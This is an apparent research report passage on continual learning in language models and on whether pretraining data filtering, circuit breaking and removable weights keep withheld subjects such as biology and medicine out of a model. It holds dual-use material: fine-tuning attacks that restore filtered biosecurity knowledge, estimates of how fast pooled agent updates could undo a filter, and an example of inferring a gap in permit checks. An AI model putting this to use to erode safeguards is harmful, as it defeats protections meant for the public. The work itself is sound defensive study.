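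This should cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because the student trains on its own answers and the teacher is nearly the same model, so the student has to change less to match it. In a test on tool use, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

To test how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could learn new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. Some test questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, were indirect and did not mention any particular article.

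| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Frozen model with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

The 98 per cent is the best evidence in these experiments that a model can use facts stored in its weights to answer a new kind of question. But the model already knew what earthquakes and humanitarian aid are, so it only had to connect new facts to familiar ideas. A restricted model would have to learn those ideas too. The method also relied on GPT-5's answers. When the teacher saw the articles without those answers, the share of answers with every detail correct fell from 89 to 75 per cent.

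The disaster experiment used a single training run, with several passes over the data. To test successive updates on skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its earlier skills declined quickly.

They also trained a separate model on each task and measured six older abilities, including general knowledge and programming. The original model averaged 65.5 on these.

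| New task | Score before training | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities after fine-tuning | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Some individual losses were larger than the averages. After self-distillation on the science questions, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, though ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 35.3. *iSDFT* (2026), a successor, describes the original method as the option that most favours new learning, because it treats the teacher's prediction as a complete solution instead of a direction for improvement.

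Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also changes all of the model's weights, so an operator has no separate part to delete and would have to restore a saved copy to undo the training.

The quality of the teacher depends on how well the model understands what it reads. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. If a restricted model can't make sense of a contract in its context, it will be a poor teacher of contract law. This supports the restriction, at least at the start. But Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, so that the teacher improved too. A restricted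 model might learn simple ideas about institutions in this way, then use them to understand harder documents. The experiments do not test whether this happens.

### Turning a document into a file of numbers

Another approach keeps the model frozen and stores each document in a separate file that the model can load. In *Cartridges* (2025), the file holds a trained version of the keys and values that attention normally computes from a text. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a language model first writes questions and answers about parts of the document. Training then adjusts the stored keys and values until the model answers as it would with the document in context. The cartridge takes up 10 to 100 times less space, so a manual of 100,000 tokens might need the space of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

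An operator can combine several cartridges without training them together. A cartridge is a form of latent memory, so the operator can delete its file but nobody can read what it contains.

Making a cartridge still takes a training run for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. Once trained on many documents, questions and answers, the hypernetwork can turn a new document into a LoRA adapter in less than a second, with no gradient steps.

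On SQuAD, a small model with such an adapter reached 82.5 per cent of the score that the same model achieved with the passage in context. Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long texts. The adapted model found it almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length the model can normally read. TTT-E2E did much worse on needle tests, but the hypernetwork had trained on exactly this kind of needle, so the SQuAD result is a better guide to ordinary documents.

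The method divides a long document into chunks and adds their contributions together:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K.

The hypernetwork computes a separate pair of small matrices for each chunk, from that chunk alone. An operator who keeps a record of the pairs can therefore subtract one chunk's contribution exactly, as with the additive memory rule, but has to know which chunk to remove. If the email about approval limits has its own chunk, deleting its pair leaves the adapter as it would have been without the email.

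These methods are now being applied to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) makes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and no document in context, the model's top prediction for the document's next token was correct 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. The model was given the correct earlier tokens at every step. The result doesn't imply that it could recite the document, because if its errors were independent, it would reproduce 20 tokens in a row correctly only about 4 per cent of the time.

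A frozen model with removable adapters forgets nothing permanently, but the adapters can interfere with one another. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that merging four adapters into one 8-billion-parameter model lowered its score on GSM8K by 10.5 points. The adapters came from public collections, so the drop may differ for adapters made from documents. *Latent Merger* (2026) tries to combine documents better by merging the hypernetwork's internal codes before it produces an adapter.

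*vSFT* (2026) applies the same technology to an agent that updates its weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments. It notes that people can store and edit the content of such adapters as ordinary language and produce the weights only when needed. This is probably the most promising arrangement for a domain restriction, because the text remains the master copy. An operator can read it, delete the line about approval limits and make a new adapter. The arrangement fails if the agent keeps an adapter after its text has changed, or if the hypernetwork itself has learned about institutions from its training documents.

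### What repeated updates do over time

The losses from these methods cannot be ranked directly, because Lin and colleagues measured a relative fall in one score after 1,000 updates, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured points lost on six benchmarks after training on one task. A method can also avoid forgetting by learning little, so a loss is informative only alongside the amount learned.

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples, and a single LoRA adapter accumulated the weight changes from all three tasks. After each task, they tested the model on all three and on a fixed set of other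 prompts.

The researchers measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the updated and original models on the fixed set. The arithmetic task consistently caused the largest increase, and Gemma 3 1B drifted more than the other two models. In some cases, the task scores alone would not have revealed harmful changes, so an operator who checked only whether the model was improving at its task could miss them.

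The whole sequence took fewer than 100 gradient steps, and the tasks were standard benchmarks rather than records of real users. Still, the study offers a practical way to monitor whether a model stays within the drift bounds that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed. Like the bounds, the method cannot identify what a model has learned, and a harmless change of answer format could be measured as large drift.

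Switching off the adapter restores the original model, including any abilities it had lost. But the adapter holds all three tasks together, so an operator could not remove only the training on science questions. If the operator had saved a copy at each stage, they could return to the one from before the science questions and repeat the arithmetic training.

### The distance from months of learning

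On current evidence, a model could probably keep learning facts from selected documents for some weeks, if someone prepared the training data and checked for forgetting. These experiments did not come close to testing whether an agent could improve at its job for months by learning from its own unsorted experience.

The number of updates is no longer the main obstacle. Nightly fine-tuning at the materials laboratory would require about 250 updates a year, and Lin and colleagues made 1,824 in a row. But each of their updates covered a single short passage, and all the disaster articles together contain less text than the laboratory produces in seven working days.

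The models also learned easier material than an agent would have to learn at work. Trivia and facts about past disasters rarely change, whereas an agent would have to change Harrow's day from Tuesday to Thursday without forgetting anything else. Lin and colleagues would like coding agents to learn from their mistakes and experience, but they tested only factual questions.

Over months, an agent's errors could also feed back into its training. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the current student as its own teacher, small random changes grew until training broke down. A slowly changing teacher prevented this in their experiments, which made only a few passes over the data.

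Using a general-purpose model to write training data creates a further risk for a restricted system. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the implications in the SEAL experiment, and GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers about disasters. If the laboratory did the same, the model could add the purpose of an approval limit to the training data, even though the laboratory's own documents mention only the amount.

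## Experiments that compare the same information in context and in weights

The materials laboratory could put its documents in the model's context when they are needed instead of training the model on them. A model may use the same facts better from its context than from its weights, or the reverse. Knoche suspected that changing the weights would work better, because it might form abstractions that reading alone does not. To test this, researchers have to give a model the same facts both ways and then ask questions whose answers must be inferred from those facts.

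### The reversal curse

An early result counted against the weights. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented celebrities. One pair of lines shows the problem:

- Training sentence: Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time".
- Test sentence to complete: The director of "A Journey Through Time" is …

According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

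The training loss helps to explain this. For a sentence that puts a name A before a description B, the loss is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A),

so gradient steps make the description more likely after the name. Someone who knew p(B | A) could work backwards with Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B). But a language model computes p(A | B) separately, from a different input, and nothing in the loss makes the two agree.

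Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that pretraining on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and this helped a lot. Other remedies train the model to fill in blanks, so that it sometimes has to predict the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained this way store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. If so, an operator who erased one version might leave the other in place.

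### The same invented facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts and gave another copy the same facts in context. Both copies then chose between possible answers.

On the celebrity test, with 3,600 training examples, the model with the facts in context was right nearly every time. Guessing among the four names would have scored about 25 per cent, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

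A second test used 69 small logic problems, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but putting the premises in context did much better.

In their largest test, which was closer to real knowledge, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with invented ones ("dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes"), and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Reading the articles in context again beat fine-tuning on reversed facts and on conclusions from two facts, though it barely helped with categories that the articles described by a single fact. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right in this test, perhaps because related facts offered another way to reach the answer. On the largest datasets, the model that read in context saw only about an eighth of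 the documents, because it handled longer contexts poorly, so its lead did not come from having more text.

Two findings complicate this result. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some questions after reading than after fine-tuning. The larger model's accuracy after reading also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that models use a long context less well when its words mean little to them. That gives some support to Byrnes's view that reading helps less without the background, although a restricted model would probably know the everyday meanings of "approval" and "limit".

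Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data included conclusions as well as facts. Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a model's context, asked it to write down what followed from them, and added its answers to the fine-tuning data, so much of the inference happened in context before training began. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrities as the model that had the documents in context, and in many cases better on the invented categories.

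### Recalling facts before answering

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) followed up on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They found that plain fine-tuning still failed on reversed celebrity facts, even with 16 attempts per question. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out what it remembered before answering. This way, a model that has learned two facts separately can bring both into its context and combine them.

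On conclusions that combine two facts, this did nearly as well as reading the documents. The habit also carried over to new material. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a second set of 7,140 documents, without reinforcement learning on them, recall worked about as well as on the first set. But a model whose training data spelled out the consequences of the first set did no better on the second set than a model with plain fine-tuning.

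Accuracy on pure reversals remained well below accuracy with the information in context. To identify a free-diver from her description, the model recalled well over a dozen celebrities, one after another, and checked each one's description against the question. This works only if the model recalls the right name and checks it correctly.

The remembered facts reappear as text, which helps an overseer. But training a restricted model to recall and combine facts about chemistry might also prepare it to use whatever it learns about purchasing from later updates.

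### Inference across training documents

A developer who removes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact may still leave hints to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied whether a model can piece together a fact from such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places labelled with codes such as "City 50337". No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris.

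After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time with no examples in context and no written reasoning. It could also use the answer to pick a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57 per cent.

In another task, the model trained mainly on single input-output pairs from functions named with random letters, and learned to write down the functions' definitions, such as x + 14. It could also work out the input from the output, an apparent exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could already invert simple functions and only had to identify each function.

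Fine-tuning beat reading examples in context on all five tasks, but the comparison was unequal. The model reading in context saw at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones, and the researchers did not let the model reading in context reason in writing. Going from 10 examples in context to 200 made little difference, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the experiment doesn't show that training information into the weights works better when both methods get the same information.

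Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are much stronger than either. Later studies found broader effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions one in which a model trained on nineteenth-century bird names behaved as though it lived in that century.

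### Rewriting a small collection many times

The most practical way to get a small set of documents into the weights is to expand it before training. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then wrote new texts about how pairs and triples of them were related, producing 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these texts and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions.

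Training on the rewritten text raised the model's accuracy without access to the books from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when it could retrieve passages from the books, so the training achieved about 80 per cent of the gain from retrieval. Training on the original books alone made the model worse, and training on repeated paraphrases of them helped much less than training on text about relations.

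Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of knowledge as links between things. If one passage links a chemical to a permit and another links the permit to an inspection, a rewritten text can link the chemical to the inspection directly. Simplified to a single rate a, the share of all possible links that the model knows after t rewritten texts is

K(t) = p + C(1 − (1 − a)ᵗ),

where p is the share that the documents state and C is the further share that follows from them. With a = 0.001, a thousand texts supply 63 per cent of the links that can be deduced, and a second thousand brings this only to 86 per cent. Links that do not follow from the documents never appear. In practice the rewriting model may add some from its own knowledge, and GPT-4 answered 51 per cent of the questions without the books.

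Newer methods outperform retrieval on most tests. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that four older recipes levelled off below retrieval, even at hundreds of millions of tokens. They then mixed equal parts of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers, and asked for documents that would help answer particular questions. The table gives percentage accuracy for two 8-billion-parameter models.

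| Material and model | Retrieval, no training | Training, no retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles, Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Stories and articles, Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical records, Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical records, Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial documents, Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial documents, Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

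Most of the differences between the first two columns are small. The first column also tests reading only the eight best passages that retrieval supplied, rather than everything. Combining retrieval with training gives a more consistent gain. This result may matter more for domain restriction, because training on some of an institution's documents could make a model better at using others that it reads later.

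Larger models need fewer rewritten tokens to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that, on the stories, a model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times as much rewritten text as original text, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. *SPA* (2026) found that the five rewritten samples per passage used in SEAL were too few, and tried up to 3,200.

*DKL* (2026) challenges the need for so much rewriting. Its training method outperformed two rivals on questions answered without documents, even when it trained only on the original text. The comparison is with other methods for training weights, so it doesn't settle whether the model understood the text as well as it would have by reading it in context.

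### Why the results differ

Whether training connects two facts seems to depend on whether the connection improves the model's predictions of the training text. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris predicts thousands of distances better, so gradient steps favour that connection. In the logic problems, the conclusion that all troff are yomp doesn't help the model predict any other training sentence, so plain fine-tuning does little to store it. Fine-tuning stores it better when the training data states it explicitly. This explanation is an inference from the experiments taken together, and none of them tested it.

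A model with both statements in context can combine them once it sees the question, so nobody has to guess in advance which conclusions will be useful. *Latent learning* (2025) similarly argues that retrieving past experiences may allow more flexible reuse, because learning in the weights can be tied more closely to the task where it happened. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) compares the routes by how well each predicts new data, and also finds that the better one depends on the data.

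Whether knowledge becomes more useful when it moves into the weights depends on the training. Plain fine-tuning on a few documents often leaves the knowledge less useful than if the model had read the documents in context. Training on many varied restatements, or on a very large number of examples that share one hidden cause, can close this gap and sometimes reverse it.

### Knowledge spread over office records

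Institutional knowledge contains both kinds of connection. Suppose no document at the laboratory states the €5,000 approval limit, but hundreds of orders show who signed them. A model that learned the limit would predict the signatures better, so nightly training might teach it a rule that no filter could find in any single document. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of examples per hidden fact and did not test how few would suffice, so it is unclear whether a year of orders would be enough.

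The gap in the permit checks, by contrast, has to be inferred from two records. One gives the limit of 2 kilograms, and the other shows that nobody compares orders with the permit until November. Concluding that excess orders will go unnoticed until then doesn't help a model predict the text of either record, so plain training would probably leave the two facts unconnected. A capable model with both records in context might connect them as soon as someone asked to get the chemical quickly.

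Rewriting could put that conclusion into the weights, but only if the rewriting model was given the records together. Yang and colleagues wrote each synthetic text from a single document. That suits a book, which covers many related things, better than a purchase order. An operator could group the laboratory's records by supplier or chemical before rewriting them. The records would also need labels, since Han and colleagues found that leaving out details such as a document's title or company lowered accuracy. For example, an email that says "keep it under five" is of little use in training unless someone adds what "it" was.

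The computing time would not be prohibitive. At Han and colleagues' ratio of 102, the laboratory's 7.5 million tokens a year would become 765 million. They estimate that generating 700 million tokens and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes 18.5 hours on one H100 chip at full speed, though real runs would be slower. The conclusions would exist as text before they entered the weights, so they could be checked first, but only an automatic filter could check all 765 million tokens, which is about the length of 6,000 novels.

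Of the materials used in these tests, the financial documents most closely resemble institutional records, and the results on them were mixed. On only 150 questions, training scored 4.6 points higher than retrieval for one model and 3.3 points lower for the other. The experiments therefore give limited support to the premise that runtime knowledge stays shallow. Plain weight updates may leave it shallow, but a good model can already draw short inferences from unfamiliar facts in its context without any update.

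### Planning over long tasks

Nearly all these scores come from questions that a model can answer in one reply. None of the experiments gave one copy of an agent a set of records in context, trained another copy on the same records, and compared how well the two carried out a task lasting days. Accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to performance on such a task. If a plan depends on ten facts and the agent gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right only 3 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. An agent that checks its work could do much better, but nobody has measured whether it would check more reliably with the records in context or in weights.

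Long tasks also require an agent to remember relevant facts that nobody has asked about. For example, while planning a synthesis, it has to notice that an approval limit matters. An agent might recall knowledge in its weights without a search, whereas an agent with a document store has to realise that there is something to look up. However, an agent that reads the relevant record can quote the exact figure. Both advantages are plausible, but the experiments provide little evidence of their size.

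The closest evidence comes from a preliminary test of learning procedures, in which Lampinen and colleagues invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative. With few examples, reading them in context generally worked better than fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, the model reading them in context hardly improved, while the fine-tuned model improved steadily. If the same holds for office procedures, a model that trains on its work for months could learn them better than one that reads a few examples each time. However, the test covered single expressions, whereas a purchasing plan may take weeks and depend on how other people respond.

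## Experiments that try to restore knowledge withheld from training

A few groups have trained a model without a subject, mostly biology or medicine, and then tried to teach it that subject. Researchers have to do this to test whether runtime learning can fill a gap that a developer made on purpose, because none of the models in the experiments described earlier lacked a whole subject.

### Building models without a subject

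O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the most detailed of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the parts of biology most relevant to biological weapons. They aimed to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers and worked questions.

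The filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the other documents and estimates how likely each one is to be about the subject. The filter removes those above a threshold.

The "strong" filter skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which took out 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The filtered models trained on some documents twice, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1 per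 cent to the total.

The term list was deliberately crude. In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98 per cent of those on the subject, but 56 per cent of all flagged documents were about something else.

### Correcting for guesses

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge but isn't dangerous itself. Guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore gave three other models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868.

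They also used a "cloze" version, which doesn't show the model the answer options together. It measures the probability the model gives each option separately, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Only 1,076 of the questions make sense in this form. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, for comparison.

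| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

On the cloze questions, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the strongly filtered one about 10, so the filter removed less than half of that margin. The rest may come from knowledge of general biology, or from clues in the answer options that the screening missed.

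The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 such questions, screened to exclude the withheld subject. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the original questions, because the researchers stopped training it once it reached that level. The knowledge that later training had to restore accounted for only 8 to 12 points.

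### Fine-tuning on the withheld subject

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filter by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the withheld subject. Two passes over the papers came to 305 million tokens and more than 10,000 gradient steps, and took about 17 hours on two chips. They ran this attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA adapters.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the withheld knowledge, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The filtered models learned the withheld material slowly, but some did learn it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, released one of the attacked models, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. According to its model card, 6,500 steps of training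 that updated all the weights raised the strongly filtered model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 34.6 to 43.4 per cent, slightly above the unfiltered model's 43.0. Its MMLU score fell by 1.6 points.

This recovery took about 187 million tokens, estimated from its share of the training steps. The figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. The card also reports no cloze score, although the filter had worked best on that test. The unfiltered model had not trained on the extra papers, so matching it does not show that the two models learn equally well.

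Some of the recovered score may come from exploiting clues in the questions rather than from restored knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the filtered models even harder to teach, but it often raised their scores on the true questions. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to use such clues. Training on real papers could have the same effect.

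### Unrelated text and text in context

A system that learns while in use would train mainly on text unrelated to the withheld subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of such training by repeating the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the withheld subject did not rise.

Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard, did much worse. It trains adapters on a finished model to scramble the model's internal activity whenever the forbidden subject comes up. It was about as good as filtering before any further training, but it wore off quickly as the model trained on Wikipedia. Ordinary updates could therefore accidentally destroy a safeguard added after training, while leaving a gap made by filtering intact. This supports the restriction, provided that the new text is unrelated to the withheld subject. A laboratory's emails would not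 meet that condition for a model that is supposed to know nothing about institutions.

Filtering the training data gave no protection when the model could read the answer in its context. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the safeguard interfered with their reading.

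Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore covers both weaknesses, but no tested combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in context. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop the model from using information in its context. A system that updates its weights during use faces something close to this combined attack in normal operation, since it trains on documents and also has documents in its context when it acts.

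The questions with abstracts only required the models to find an answer stated in a paragraph, which is far easier than solving the problems in Byrnes's thought experiment. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can look up information on a subject withheld from its training. It is still unknown whether the model could use that information to plan.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give a malicious person little help, because the person could use the same tool directly. This argument is weaker if the concern is that the system itself will act on what it reads. They also think the weakness could be useful, because a company could give a filtered model access to documents on the subject only when it works for trusted users.

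### How long 305 million tokens would take to read

The claim that continual learning makes filtering less useful depends partly on how fast a working system would meet the withheld subject. The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. If an attack needs T tokens, and n agents each read r relevant tokens a day and pool what they learn, the time is

days = T / (n × r).

One agent that reads a million relevant tokens a day needs 305 days to match the full attack. A thousand such agents that share their updates need about seven hours. The table also includes the materials laboratory and treats all 30,000 of its tokens per working day as relevant. The last row assumes that a model rewrites each day's documents at a ratio of 102 to 1, which Han and colleagues estimated for a 14-billion-parameter model.

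| Learner | Full attack (305 million tokens) | Recovery on the model card (187 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, a million tokens a day | 305 days | 187 days |
| A thousand agents that share updates | 7.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| The laboratory's own documents | 41 years | 25 years |
| The laboratory's documents, rewritten | 100 working days | 61 working days |

The differences between the rows matter more than the exact figures. A single office produces too little text to repeat the attack within a model's useful life. A large company that trains one set of weights on the work of many agents could produce enough in a morning, so limiting how widely updates are shared would protect a restriction more than limiting how much any one agent reads.

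The two faster rows probably overstate the speed, because a thousand agents handling similar purchase orders, or a model training on rewritten documents, read much less new information than the token count suggests. On the other hand, the attack used only about 150 million distinct tokens, because it went through the papers twice. The figures are also for relearning a specialty broadly enough to do better on hundreds of questions, and learning one approval limit takes far fewer tokens.

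Some tokens also help much more than others. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model learned from which text, fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, most of them from the same collection of papers. The software estimated how much each token had helped the model with biosecurity questions. Retraining without the tenth of the tokens rated most helpful raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while leaving out a random tenth raised it by 0.003. A system that happened to read mostly the helpful passages might need far fewer than 187 million tokens.

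### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and still misses fragments of the material it is meant to catch. GPT-2's developers found that the model had learned basic French from occasional phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, take this as a reason to filter individual tokens. In an article about greenhouse vegetables, for example, their filter would target the words on food poisoning and keep the rest.

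The researchers tried two ways of withholding medical knowledge. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a neutral placeholder, so the model doesn't read them either. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to withhold medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

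Removing medical tokens from the training data left the largest model with the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and did as well as them in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

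These large ratios measure how ignorant a model is at release. The ratios for how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge are much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that randomises a trained model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU. Relative to their pretraining compute, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, whichever method was used.

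*DETER* (2026) tries to make relearning harder by suppressing the subject during pretraining as well as withholding it from the finished model. Its suppressed models needed substantially more fine-tuning than token-filtered ones to predict medical papers well, and the gap was wider in a model with 521 million parameters than in smaller ones. But by the end of fine-tuning, the two kinds of model performed similarly on medical questions. A method can therefore slow a model's relearning of how to predict text on a subject without lastingly limiting its ability to answer questions about it.

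Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier reading the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as with an unfiltered model, but was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A restricted model that learns during use may therefore be able to help flag material from its forbidden subject as a whole, but probably not to pick out the dangerous parts.

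### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filters depend on labels, and labels contain mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model train on the unwanted subject but steer what it learns into a few weights that they later delete. They call the method selective gradient masking. In each block of the network they reserve 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

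- Text labelled as the unwanted subject may change only the reserved weights.
- Text that is certainly about something else trains the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The third group inevitably contains some unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues measured how much of it leaks into the other weights by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, they also receive most of the updates from unlabelled Spanish text.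 Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

For a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. Deleting the removable weights took out more knowledge of biology than either of two document filters did for the same reduction in general knowledge, but the method used 5 to 6 per cent more computation. They then fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The model with removable weights needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology, as did the model trained with a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model whose filter had removed only biology needed 85 million, and the model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

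The whole Wikipedia collection held about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models needed roughly two thirds as many to catch up. They were learning the subject almost from the beginning, as expected if they really lacked the knowledge.

For both studies, the table gives the amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo each method, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo RMU.

| Method | Rathi and Radford (medicine) | Shilov and colleagues (biology) |
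|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7 |
| Token filter, loss masking | 3 | not tested |
| Token filter, removal | 13 | not tested |
| Removable weights | not tested | 7 |

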